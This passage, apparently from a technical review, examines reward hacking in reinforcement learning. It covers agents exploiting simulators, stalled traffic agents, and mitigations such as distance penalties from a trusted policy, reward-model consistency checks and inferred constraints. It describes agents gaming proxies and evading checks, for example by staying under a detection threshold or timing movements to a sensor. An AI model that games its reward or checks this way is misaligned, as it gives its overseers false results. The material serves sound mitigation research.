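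An energy budget would probably miss the seekers that surf on boxes. Their push does work on them, and if the designer counts that as motor work, the energy balances. Surfing violates conservation of momentum instead. If the agent and box together weigh 20 kg and accelerate from rest to 1 m/s, something outside them must supply a forward impulse of 20 newton-seconds, but friction from the floor pushes the box backwards. A momentum constraint would flag this, though Baker and colleagues did not train agents under one. A designer who knows about the error would do better to correct the simulator, so the constraint is more useful against errors that nobody has found.

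Some simulator exploits break no physical law. According to Dharna and colleagues, agents in StarCraft II learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought for them.

### Standing still

Now suppose the same robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, plus a reward for speed. If it stands still for 1,000 steps, it collects 1,000. It also satisfies every dynamics constraint described so far, because its energy doesn't change, its motors do no mechanical work, and its next state matches any sound prediction. These constraints rule out impossible behaviour but don't change the reward for possible behaviour. If rounding errors also trigger the constraint during fast movement, standing still becomes the easiest way to comply.

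Gaming still occurs on real hardware, where everything the agent does is physically possible. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real circuit as an oscillator with a steady 25 kHz signal. The winning circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but it had become a radio receiver and did not oscillate stably.

### Stalled traffic

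Stopping also earned a high score in a recent traffic simulator. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a neural network on recorded traffic to generate eight seconds of movement for each simulated road user, or agent. An engineer can steer the agents by requesting a higher score for safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration. Each score is a negative sum of penalties. Despite its name, the speed score penalises moving and turning fast, so a stationary agent gets the best possible score.

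The table compares three versions of the model when steered for the speed score. An agent counts as stalled if it moves less than 0.1 m in a tenth of a second, an average speed below 1 m/s.

| Version | Gain in speed score | Stalled agents | Average speed relative to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 40,000 training steps | 51.3 | 75.9% | 61% |
| Later version with the old safety labels, 200,000 steps | 9.5 | 65.4% | 94% |
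| Final version, 200,000 steps | 8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% |

The early version gained six times as much as the final one, largely by suppressing movement. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they measured both the score and the movement behind it. The early version's 76% stall rate overstates the problem, because about 65% of agents stalled in the final version too, and steering added only 2.1 percentage points to that. Many of the stalled agents were probably parked or waiting. The fall in average speed to 61% is clearer evidence of suppressed movement.

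The model also learned by imitating recordings instead of maximising a reward, so the result shows how a score can mislead, not what a reinforcement learning agent would do. It is also unclear what fixed the stalling. Lu and colleagues say their new way of labelling the training data addresses stalling and one other failure, but the later version with the old labels stalled hardly more than the final one. Longer training, or other changes made after the early version, would explain the improvement better.

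They describe their checks as tests of physical plausibility, but the check that exposed the stationary car compared its speed with recorded traffic. A stationary car is physically plausible, so this check is closer to a limit on distance from trusted behaviour. Even this check can miss a misleading score. Steering for map compliance raised the map score used in training by 0.61, while a direct measure of staying on the road fell by 0.12.

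### Penalties for rough movement

Researchers also call penalties on force or abrupt movement "physics-based", though these have little to do with whether a movement is possible. Two students on a Stanford course tested such penalties on a simulated robot arm. Their report is unrefereed coursework and gives no results from repeated training runs. The language model GPT-4o wrote the rewards for two tasks (picking up an object and placing it at a target, and sliding an object to a target), then revised them based on training results.

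The students added penalties for large actions, jerks (abrupt changes of action) and rough handling of the object, each growing with the square of the excess over a threshold. They compared this with two other remedies. One, a reward ensemble, used the lowest of three rewards that the language model had written, so that an exploit would have to score well on all three. The other penalised the policy for departing from a reference policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The table shows the success rate and the share of steps with large actions or jerks:

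| Training | Pick and place: success | Large actions | Jerks | Slide: success | Large actions | Jerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised reward alone | 52% | 15.5% | 24.4% | 64% | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Physics-based penalties | 3% | 59.2% | 0.1% | 62% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Lowest of three rewards | 4% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 52% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| KL penalty | 93% | 23.3% | 57.5% | 58% | 2.2% | 9.9% |

The physics-based penalties made the sliding motion much gentler and barely lowered its success rate. In the pick-and-place task, they nearly eliminated jerks, but the arm also almost never succeeded, probably because grasping takes quick corrections. Large actions became almost four times as common there, even though the penalties applied to them. An arm that pushes hard in one direction without changing course would produce that pattern. When the students multiplied the weight of the penalties by ten,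 success at sliding fell from 62% to zero.

The students looked for specification gaming and found little. They measured how closely each reward correlated with success across episodes. The one clear mismatch was in the first draft of the sliding reward, which gave credit for getting close to the target but no extra credit for reaching it. Its correlation with success was 0.28, and the arm succeeded 14% of the time. Revising the reward raised the correlation to 0.87 and the success rate to 64%, a larger gain in success on that task than any of the three remedies produced.

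Correlation with success is a weak test of a reward, because a reward can score rare successes above failures even when the arm learns almost nothing from it. With physics-based penalties, the pick-and-place reward had a correlation of 0.99 with success, but that figure is based on about three successes in 100 episodes.

### Rejecting suspect experience

Physical checks also fail when the robot moves normally but a sensor reports the wrong reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* proposes checking the agent's experience instead. The method applies to algorithms that store past *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and learn from random samples of them. It starts from data free of gaming, to which it fits a model of the reward and an estimate of future return. It then handles each new transition as follows:

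1. Compare the observed reward with the model's prediction. If they are close, store the transition.
2. If they differ, train two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without.
3. Run both copies and score them with the current reward model and return estimate.
4. Store the transition if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

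Step 2 matters because a surprising reward can be legitimate. In a small grid test, an agent that discarded every surprising reward lost useful experience and never learned the best policy. Comparing the agent before and after a single update didn't work reliably either, because one update barely changes behaviour. In the continuous-control tests, each copy trained for 10,000 updates.

The team built loopholes into standard simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, normally earns a reward for forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. The altered version imitates an optical sensor that overestimates speed close to the ground. When the front tip of the body is more than 23 cm below its reference height and the speed exceeds 6, the runner earns 1 extra unit of reward for each millimetre below that height. This adds at least 230 per step, far more than speed alone earns.

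In Reacher, an arm is meant to move its tip to a random target. The altered version gives a one-time bonus of 50 if the tip stays in a specific small region for 15 consecutive steps. Neither exploit requires physically impossible movement, so a dynamics constraint would allow both.

TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm, consistently discovered the Reacher button when a target fell by chance inside the button's region. Holding still there was also the correct behaviour in those episodes. The transition is suspect because the arm would learn from it to return to the region when the target is elsewhere. Rejecting the transition prevents this but also discards an example of the arm doing its task.

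Over ten training runs per task, the method avoided the exploits and performed about as well on the true objective as an agent trained on the true reward. The team recorded the true objective separately, so these results measure gaming directly. On HalfCheetah, the method's average performance was slightly below that agent's, though within the margin of error. The team suggests that the likely causes are occasional rejection of legitimate transitions and the restarts that follow a rejection, but does not separate their effects.

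The theory allows for such mistakes. If each score is within ε of the copy's true return, the method rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Between those bounds it can err either way. Suppose ε is 10 and the copy without the transition has a true return of 100. A transition that lowers the return to 85 could pass, because the copy without it might score 90 and the copy with it 95. The method would reject a transition that lowers the return to 79, because the copy with it would score at most 89 and the copy without it at least 90. Small errors in the reward model also add up over many steps. With the HalfCheetah settings, an error of up to 0.1 per step allows an ε of about 10.

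A simpler method did almost as well on the simulated robots. The team froze the reward model after the initial random exploration and trained the agent on its predictions, accepting every transition. This agent matched one trained on the true reward on all three robot tasks and two of the four grid tasks. The full method was somewhat more dependable on HalfCheetah, where one run in ten fell below the worst run with the true reward, compared with three in ten for the frozen model. But the full method took 4.2 times as long to train as ordinary TD3 on HalfCheetah and 1.8 times as long on Reacher. For these robots, most of the protection seems to come from learning the reward before the agent could find the loophole.

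Modification-Considering Value Learning is a consistency check, not a constrained Markov decision process. It has no cost function, cost limit or multiplier. It restricts what the agent learns from instead of what the agent does, so the agent can still find the exploit by chance while exploring.

The check also catches an exploit only if its reward differs from what the reward model predicts. The team acknowledges that it would not stop the boat in CoastRunners if the reward model had already learned that hitting targets earns reward. The check can also miss small exploits. On HalfCheetah, the method examines a transition only if its reward differs from the prediction by at least 2, so a loophole that adds 1.9 to the reward at each step could add 1,900 over a 1,000-step episode without triggering a check.

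## Limits on distance from a trusted policy

A stalled car can pass a check on physical plausibility but stand out when compared with ordinary traffic. If a designer has a *trusted policy*, such as a model of human driving or a controller already in use, training can penalise an agent for departing from it. The designer doesn't have to list exploits in advance, but the penalty may also discourage good behaviour that the trusted policy never showed.

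### A car that never merges

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built a set of tasks that later work on reward hacking has reused. They trained agents on flawed proxies and recorded the true objective separately, so they could measure gaming directly. Three of the tasks matter here:

| Task | What the agent controls | True objective | Flawed proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
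| Traffic | Acceleration of a few cars where a ramp joins a highway | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Average speed replaces commute time |
| Glucose | Insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated diabetes patient | Low total cost of treatment | Low health risk |
| Pandemic | Whether to raise, lower or keep restrictions each day | Health, economy and political cost | Political cost left out |

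The traffic and glucose tasks are continuous control, while the pandemic task has only three actions.

In the traffic task, agents with small neural networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and every car travels at 20 m/s, the average speed is 20 m/s. If it stays stopped and the others travel at 25 m/s, the average rises to 23.75 m/s, even though the ramp car never finishes its trip.

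Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. For five of their nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. A designer who tested the traffic reward on a small agent would have had no warning. The true reward also fell when the team made the traffic agent more capable in another way, by letting it choose its acceleration more precisely, while its proxy reward stayed about the same. But capability doesn't always lead to gaming. In an Atari game where the proxy rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks also tended to score more points, which was the true objective.

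The glucose result is a weaker example of gaming. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the team calculated that the treatment cost more overall. Many patients would accept the higher cost in return for the lower risk. Later papers reverse the two rewards, so the agent trains on the cost of insulin and the true objective is the patient's health.

### Correlation on trusted behaviour

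Average speed looks like a good proxy because high speeds go with short commutes in ordinary traffic. Building on this observation, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy does.

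This definition is less strict about the proxy than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which a single pair of policies ranked in opposite order makes a proxy hackable. Here the proxy may be wrong by any amount in situations that the trusted policy never reaches. This definition is also more lenient towards the agent. An agent that exploits a loophole but still beats the trusted policy is not reward hacking, even if the designer would object to the exploit.

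The correlation between proxy and true reward depends on whose behaviour the designer measures. Pan and colleagues compared total rewards over whole runs of agents trained on the proxy, from both early and late in training. The correlation was positive in most tasks, including some where gaming occurred, but negative in the merging task when the proxy was average speed. In a version of the same task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation across individual states and actions of a policy that imitates human drivers.

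### A lower bound on the true reward

The definition leads to a guarantee. To put the two rewards on the same scale, subtract from each its average under the trusted policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the rescaled true reward T and the rescaled proxy P. Under the trusted policy both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is r. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and an error:

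P = rT + e

Under the trusted policy, the error averages 0 and has a variance of 1 − r². A new policy visits states and actions with different frequencies, so it may find places where the error is large. Let μ be its occupancy measure and μ₀ that of the trusted policy. The new policy's average error is Σμe, which equals Σ(μ − μ₀)e because Σμ₀e is zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large this can be:

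Σ(μ − μ₀)e ≤ √(Σμ₀e²) × √(Σ(μ − μ₀)²/μ₀) = √((1 − r²)χ²)

Here χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, is the sum Σ(μ − μ₀)²/μ₀, which grows as the two occupancy measures move apart. Substituting this limit into the first equation and rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The proxy and true gains are improvements over the trusted policy, measured in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 at χ² = 0.25 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25. At χ² = 1, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain, because the bound falls to −0.125.

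To raise the bound, the agent maximises its proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. The designer can measure σ but needs the true reward to measure r. The guarantee also fails if the new policy does anything that the trusted policy never does, because μ₀ is then zero and χ² is infinite.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

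Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise differences in actions instead. At each state the new policy visits, they compare the two policies' action probabilities using the KL divergence, Σp log(p/p₀). But two policies that choose almost the same actions can take a robot to very different places.

Suppose a robot is either on a path or off it. On the path, the trusted policy steps off with probability 0.01% at each step. Off the path, the robot gets back with probability 0.99% per step, whatever it does. In the long run it spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99) = 1% of its time off the path. Under a new policy that steps off with probability 0.99%, the robot spends half its time off the path, even though the two policies differ in only about one choice in a hundred.

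The table compares ways of measuring the distance between the two policies. The last column repeats the calculation for a more careful trusted policy, which is off the path only 0.01% of the time.

| Measure | Trusted policy off the path 1% of the time | Trusted policy off the path 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, actions | 0.018 | 0.041 |
| Chi-squared divergence, actions | 0.48 | 49 |
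| KL divergence, occupancy | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Chi-squared divergence, occupancy | 24 | 2,499 |

The change in the first column barely affects an action penalty, but it does affect both occupancy measures. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio μ/μ₀, and the chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself. When being off the path becomes a hundred times rarer under the trusted policy, the occupancy KL divergence rises by a factor of 2.4. The chi-squared divergence rises about a hundredfold, and its square root, which the penalty uses, rises about tenfold.

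Laidlaw and colleagues give a more realistic example in the glucose simulator, where a policy gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each decision. Each action is close to the trusted one, but the small reductions add up and the patient's glucose level ends far outside the healthy range. The researchers also prove that for any correlation below 1, and almost any penalty on action differences, some environment contains a policy that improves the penalised objective and lowers the true reward.

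This fits earlier results from Pan and colleagues, who tried to detect gaming by comparing a suspect policy's actions with a trusted policy's at the states the suspect visited. For the average-speed proxy, detectors based on the average difference rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53% or 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector based on the range of differences did so 71% of the time. The samples were small, with 23 policies for this proxy, and they did not test detectors based on occupancy.

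### Estimating the distance

In a continuous task nobody can count visits to every state, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy ratio with a second neural network, the *discriminator*. Their algorithm, ORPO, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and the trusted policy for the same number of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy produced each state and action.
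3. Convert its output into an estimate of μ/μ₀, and average the estimates to find χ².
4. Subtract λ(μ/μ₀)/√χ² from the proxy reward at each step.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with PPO.

In the first column of the path example, the new policy is off the path 50 times as often as the trusted one, and √χ² is about 4.9. The penalty is about 10λ for each step off the path and 0.1λ for each step on it.

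### A fixed weight and a distance limit

Because λ stays constant during training, ORPO applies a penalty, not a constraint. A designer who preferred to set a greatest distance d could maximise the proxy return J subject to √χ² ≤ d. The Lagrangian is

J(π) − λ(√χ² − d)

For any fixed λ, maximising this is the same as maximising ORPO's objective. A learned λ would instead change during training to keep the distance within d. Unlike in an ordinary CMDP, the cost of visiting a state depends on how often the policy visits it.

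The two approaches can give very different policies. Suppose that moving away from the trusted policy in some direction raises the proxy return by 0.5 per unit of distance, up to a distance of 3. With a fixed weight of 0.6, the agent stays at the trusted policy, and with a weight of 0.4 it moves the full 3 units. A limit of d = 1 stops it at 1. The multiplier for that limit is exactly 0.5, which makes all distances up to 3 score equally, just as the two gaits tied at their best multiplier. A distance limit therefore gives finer control, but the designer has to guess d instead of λ.

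### Results on five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks and on two others. In one, a language model learns from a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true objective. In the other, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid and can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

In three tasks, the trusted policy was a network trained to imitate existing strategies. In traffic, it imitated a standard model of human driving; in glucose control, a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned; and in the pandemic task, a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. The trusted language model was trained on example answers. The trusted tomato robot was trained on the true reward, with one action in ten replaced by a random one.

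The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
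| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −58.4 | −10.24 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −54.7 | −10.68 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the trusted policy. The team had tuned the training settings to ensure this, so the table measures how well penalties stop gaming that would otherwise occur, not how common gaming is. The language model has no separate occupancy results because it gives a single answer to each prompt. Its answers can't change which prompts it sees, so the two kinds of penalty are the same.

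Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. Penalties on state-action occupancy did better than penalties on actions in all four tasks that had both. The difference was largest in the glucose task, where penalising actions gave no improvement over the trusted controller. Penalties on state occupancy were less reliable, and in the traffic task both versions did slightly or considerably worse than the action penalties.

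The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less than theory suggests. Chi-squared did much better on the tomato task and slightly better in most other comparisons, but the best pandemic result used KL on state occupancy. The main table also understates KL's performance on the tomato task, since the full results include a median of 7.62 for KL on state occupancy, though this is still well below 9.

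A median over five runs can hide two failures. With a KL penalty on state occupancy in traffic, the spread between runs was 22.6 thousand around a median of −1.34 thousand. One run gaming as badly as the unpenalised agents would produce a spread of about that size. One of the five language models with a KL penalty gamed its reward. In a second test, a judge model preferred the gaming model's answers to the trusted model's only 12% of the time. The lowest figure for models with a chi-squared penalty was 52%.

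### Choosing the weight

Each penalty result in the table uses the weight that gave the highest true reward, or close to it. The agents never trained on the true reward, but a designer would need it to choose the weight this way.

The full results show how much depends on it. The weights below are multiples of σ, for chi-squared on state-action occupancy:

| Weight | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
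|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −164.0 | −27.16 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −127.0 | −11.17 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −93.3 | −11.65 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −55.2 | −12.02 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −47.5 | −12.18 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −50.9 | −12.34 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −113.3 | −12.20 |
| *Trusted policy* | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |

In the traffic task, protection rose from almost none at a weight of 0.05 to nearly complete at 0.1, although the large spread at 0.1 suggests that some runs still failed. At 0.2, the median beat the trusted policy in three of the tasks, and 0.2 was also the best weight in the fourth, the tomato task. A weight of 0.2 could therefore have worked for all four, though its advantage in the pandemic task was smaller than the variation between runs.

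The formula λ = σ√(1 − r²) gives a weight of 0.2 only if the correlation r is 0.98, and it gives 0.44 at r = 0.9. A designer could estimate the correlation by asking people to score a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour, which is easier than scoring every policy that training might produce. An error in this estimate changes the weight most when the correlation is high.

The glucose result at a weight of 1 conflicts with the theory. The proxy return cannot rise by more than σ√χ², so at λ = σ the penalty cancels any possible gain. An exact optimiser would gain nothing by leaving the trusted policy, where training started. Yet the agents earned considerably worse true rewards than that policy. The likely causes are errors in the estimated distance and in the policy updates, so a heavy penalty does not guarantee safety.

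### Training for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, continue from the same definition. Instead of using one bound for a given proxy, they consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy on trusted behaviour. For each policy they find the reward function in this set that would make it look worst, and they train the policy to do as well as possible on that one. The worst case has an exact formula, again in standard deviations:

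worst true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.5 and χ² = 0.25, the new formula gives 0.40, while the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues gives 0.25. At χ² = 1 it gives −0.12, almost the same as their bound. Both expressions are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). The new formula therefore can't be used to show that any additional policy is better than the trusted one, but it gives a more accurate minimum for the size of the improvement.

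A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known features such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. This rules out implausible rewards, and the designer can see from the worst-case weights which features a policy neglects.

Liu and colleagues report that both versions had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive with it on the true reward, so the gain is mainly in robustness. They also drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the general version had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature it had not trained on.

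Part of the improvement came from training the discriminator for longer. The original ORPO updates the discriminator only a few times per round, so the discriminator underestimates how unusual some states are, and the policy visits them. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the longer schedule, the policy made far fewer visits to states and actions that the trusted policy never reached. Such poor estimates may also explain why some glucose agents did worse under a heavy penalty.

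The comparison has a weakness where gaming is most likely, in regions that the trusted policy never visits. The team left trajectories that entered these regions out of the reward averages and separately reported how much time each policy spent there. A reward can be arbitrarily bad in these regions without affecting the correlation, so the averages may make any policy that enters them look better than it is.

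Liu and colleagues object that ORPO's tuning relies on the true reward. They instead chose the correlation r by the worst-case return, which gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic task and 0.9 for glucose. This is more realistic, but the worst case depends on r, and they acknowledge that it is hard to say which worst case is meaningful without knowing the correlation.

### Repairing the proxy

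Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use a trusted policy, but they use it to learn a correction to the proxy rather than to limit the agent's behaviour. In the traffic task, a judge would prefer a run in which the ramp car merges to one in which it waits forever, so the correction would come to lower the reward for waiting. A better way of merging would not be penalised just because human drivers never use it.

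That advantage depends on the judge, and the method's good results came from simulated judgements. A distance penalty needs only recordings of trusted behaviour, while judging traffic without error requires data on every car's commute, which the designer failed to measure when choosing average speed. Repairing the reward is more promising when people can compare two runs more easily than they can write a reward. Otherwise, a distance penalty at least limits how far the agent can exploit the error.

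### When the trusted policy is mediocre

The main objection to staying close to a trusted policy is that it blocks good new behaviour along with exploits. One way to test this is to measure how much each penalised agent closed the gap between the trusted policy and an agent trained on the true reward. With the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy, agents closed 84% of this gap in the traffic task and 86% in the glucose task. In the pandemic task they closed 11%, and the best penalty of any kind closed 21%.

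The objection is therefore weak for the glucose and traffic tasks, where the agents started from competent controllers and could improve by adjusting them. It is strong for the pandemic task, where much better policies existed but the agents did not find them at any penalty weight. At the lowest weight they gamed the proxy, and at higher weights they stayed near strategies that governments had already tried. Still, the penalised pandemic agents did far better than the unpenalised ones, whose true reward was less than half as good as the trusted policy's.

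A proof by Laidlaw and colleagues strengthens the objection. For any correlation below 1, there are environments in which a policy beats the trusted one on both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy can raise their bound above zero. Suppose a trusted walking robot gallops in 0.1% of its steps, and galloping all the time would be better. If its galloping steps are otherwise unchanged, χ² for always galloping is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999. At a correlation of r = 0.8, the proxy would have to improve by 0.6 × √999, or 19 standard deviations, before the bound guaranteed any benefit. An exploit equally rare under the trusted policy would face the same penalty.

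Many robot tasks have no trusted policy to start from. The brick-stacking arm, for example, had no competent stacking policy to stay close to. Demonstrations can fill the gap, but an agent kept close to them will have difficulty finding better movements that the demonstrators never tried. A designer could also work in stages, letting the agent move a short distance, checking the resulting policy and adopting it as the new trusted one. Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. kept the trusted policy fixed throughout training, so their results don't show how far an agent could safely move this way.

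## Constraint functions that are wrong

Most constraints, unlike a limit on distance from a trusted policy, require someone to write a cost function. If the function is wrong, training still enforces it, and the log shows full compliance.

### A walker with the right average height

A designer wants a two-legged robot to walk upright with its torso about 1.0 m above the floor. The reward is forward speed, and the constraint requires an average torso height of 1.0 m over each episode. Suppose the robot moves fastest by crouching and leaping, spending half its time with its torso at 0.6 m and half at 1.4 m. The robot keeps bouncing because its average torso height is 1.0 m, so there is no violation to make the multiplier change.

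The error is in the *aggregation over time*. The designer objects to any large departure from 1.0 m, but averaging the heights lets the crouches cancel the leaps. Measuring each departure before averaging prevents this:

|average of h − 1.0| = 0 m, but average of |h − 1.0| = 0.4 m

A limit of 0.1 m on the average would let the robot bounce for a quarter of the time, so the designer needs a limit at every time step.

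A per-step constraint can still have the *wrong limit*. If an ordinary stride moves the torso 5 cm up or down, a limit of 10 cm allows walking and forbids bouncing. A limit of 50 cm also allows bouncing, while a limit of 2 cm forbids even walking, so the robot may have to stand still to comply.

With the limit at 10 cm, the robot could bend forward and run with its torso horizontal, 1.0 m above the floor. The designer wanted an upright robot but limited the *wrong quantity*, height instead of tilt. Even with a limit on tilt added, the feet could still slide or stamp. This is an *omission*, because the constraint doesn't cover the feet, just as a cost function for Osei's cleaning robot might cover rugs but not abandoned dirt.

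The measurement can also be faulty. If the robot bounces once a second and the sensor takes one reading a second, every reading could fall just as the torso passes 1.0 m, and the log would show a level walk. This would rarely happen by chance, but training could produce it, because bouncing makes the robot faster and incurs no penalty as long as its rhythm matches the sensor's.

| Error | What would reveal it |
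|---|---|
| Aggregation over time | The height at every step |
| Limit | The same heights, compared with those of ordinary walking |
| Quantity | A measure of tilt, or a video |
| Omission | A video, if someone notices the feet |
| Measurement | A second sensor, or faster readings |

A designer can often correct the aggregation or the limit using data the robot already records, but the other errors require new data. The multiplier indicates an error only when the limit is too tight to meet, in which case it keeps rising, as it did when Roy and colleagues required a game character never to touch the ground.

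### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

A designer can have an algorithm infer constraints from examples of good behaviour instead of writing a cost function. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulator that rewards an agent for reaching a goal quickly. The shortest route crosses the lower of two bridges. In the real world a lion occupies that bridge, so an expert takes the upper one. Anyone who knows the reward can infer that the expert had some reason to give up the shorter route.

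To express this inference as a probability, the method assumes that the expert never chooses a forbidden trajectory and chooses a permitted trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(βR(τ)), where R is the return and β measures how reliably the expert picks the best option. For example, suppose β is 1 and the returns are 2 for the lower bridge, 1 for the upper bridge, and −4 for a long detour around the river.

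| Forbidden routes | Chance that the expert takes the upper bridge | Chance that ten demonstrations all use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 2 in a million |
| Lower bridge | 99.3% | 94% |
| Lower bridge and detour | 100% | 100% |

Ten demonstrations give overwhelming evidence that something is wrong with the lower bridge, but almost none about the detour, which the expert would rarely take anyway. Yet the demonstrations are most probable when the detour is forbidden too. An algorithm that only maximised this probability would forbid everything the expert didn't do, so the team adds a term that favours the smallest constraint that explains the data.

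In a continuous task nobody can check every state in turn, so a neural network ζ(s, a) learns how permissible each action is, from 0 for forbidden to 1 for allowed. Training works as follows:

1. Train a policy to maximise the reward while keeping the cost 1 − ζ close to zero, using a Lagrange multiplier.
2. Record trajectories from this policy.
3. Raise ζ at the states and actions in the expert's trajectories and lower it at those in the policy's. Where both go equally often, the two changes cancel.
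4. Repeat step 3 on the same trajectories, reweighting them as ζ changes, until they no longer represent the current constraint well.
5. Return to step 1 with the new ζ.

The policy searches for high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided, and the constraint network learns to forbid it. This repeats until the policy can no longer gain reward by departing from the expert's behaviour.

### The lap track and the barred region

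The team's test for reward hacking resembles the boat in the lagoon. The designers want an agent to travel clockwise around a rectangular track, but it can move in either direction and earns a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. An agent trained on the reward alone steps off one of these tiles and back onto it, which earns 3 on every second step. An agent that goes around the track could match that only if half of the tiles had dollar signs.

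The expert provided one demonstration of 200 steps, and the agent matched the expert's performance using the constraint inferred from it. Anwar and colleagues knew which behaviour was cheating and recorded it separately, so this experiment measures gaming directly. It is also a very easy case, because the agent has only two actions and forbidding one of them fully determines its behaviour.

The other tests used two simulated robots with continuous states and actions, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The team rewarded both for distance covered regardless of direction, and moving backwards was easier for both. In the true environment, but not in the training simulator, an episode ended if the robot went more than 3 units behind its starting point. The method learned constraints from 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, and under those constraints the robots performed as well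 as the experts.

GAIL-Constraint, a comparison method, did equally well on all three tasks. It trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, then adds log ζ to the reward, which heavily penalises behaviour unlike the expert's. The two methods performed differently only when the team transferred the constraints learned with Ant to new robots. These were an Ant with two disabled legs and Point, which earned its reward by moving around a circle with a radius of 10 units, about 40% of which lies inside the barred region.

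With the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method, both new robots matched an expert. With the GAIL-Constraint version, they never entered the barred region but earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint, whose episodes ended soon after they entered it. GAIL-Constraint had probably forbidden much more than the barred region. Its constraint worked for the original Ant because that robot could do its task without leaving the expert's usual states. A limit on distance from a trusted policy works in the same way. A designer who tested only the original robot would have had no reason to prefer one constraint to the other.

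### Several constraints for the same behaviour

More demonstrations of the same kind would not fully solve this problem. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour. If no expert ever enters a room, the room may be forbidden or merely useless. Algorithms usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming the reward is known and choosing the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations.

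Choosing the smallest constraint is a convention, and it can be wrong. In the bridge example, the smallest constraint leaves the detour open. If a second lion lives on the detour, the demonstrations contain no evidence of it, and an agent that finds the upper bridge closed will take the detour and meet the lion.

The assumption of a known reward matters more for gaming, because gaming occurs when the reward is wrong. The algorithm then attributes the whole difference between the expert and a reward-maximiser to a constraint. On the lap track, this constraint made up for the faulty reward. But the designers wanted the agent to complete laps, and the algorithm expressed that goal as a ban on certain moves. The ban would be useless on a track where the agent should travel the other way, whereas a reward for laps in a marked direction would still work.

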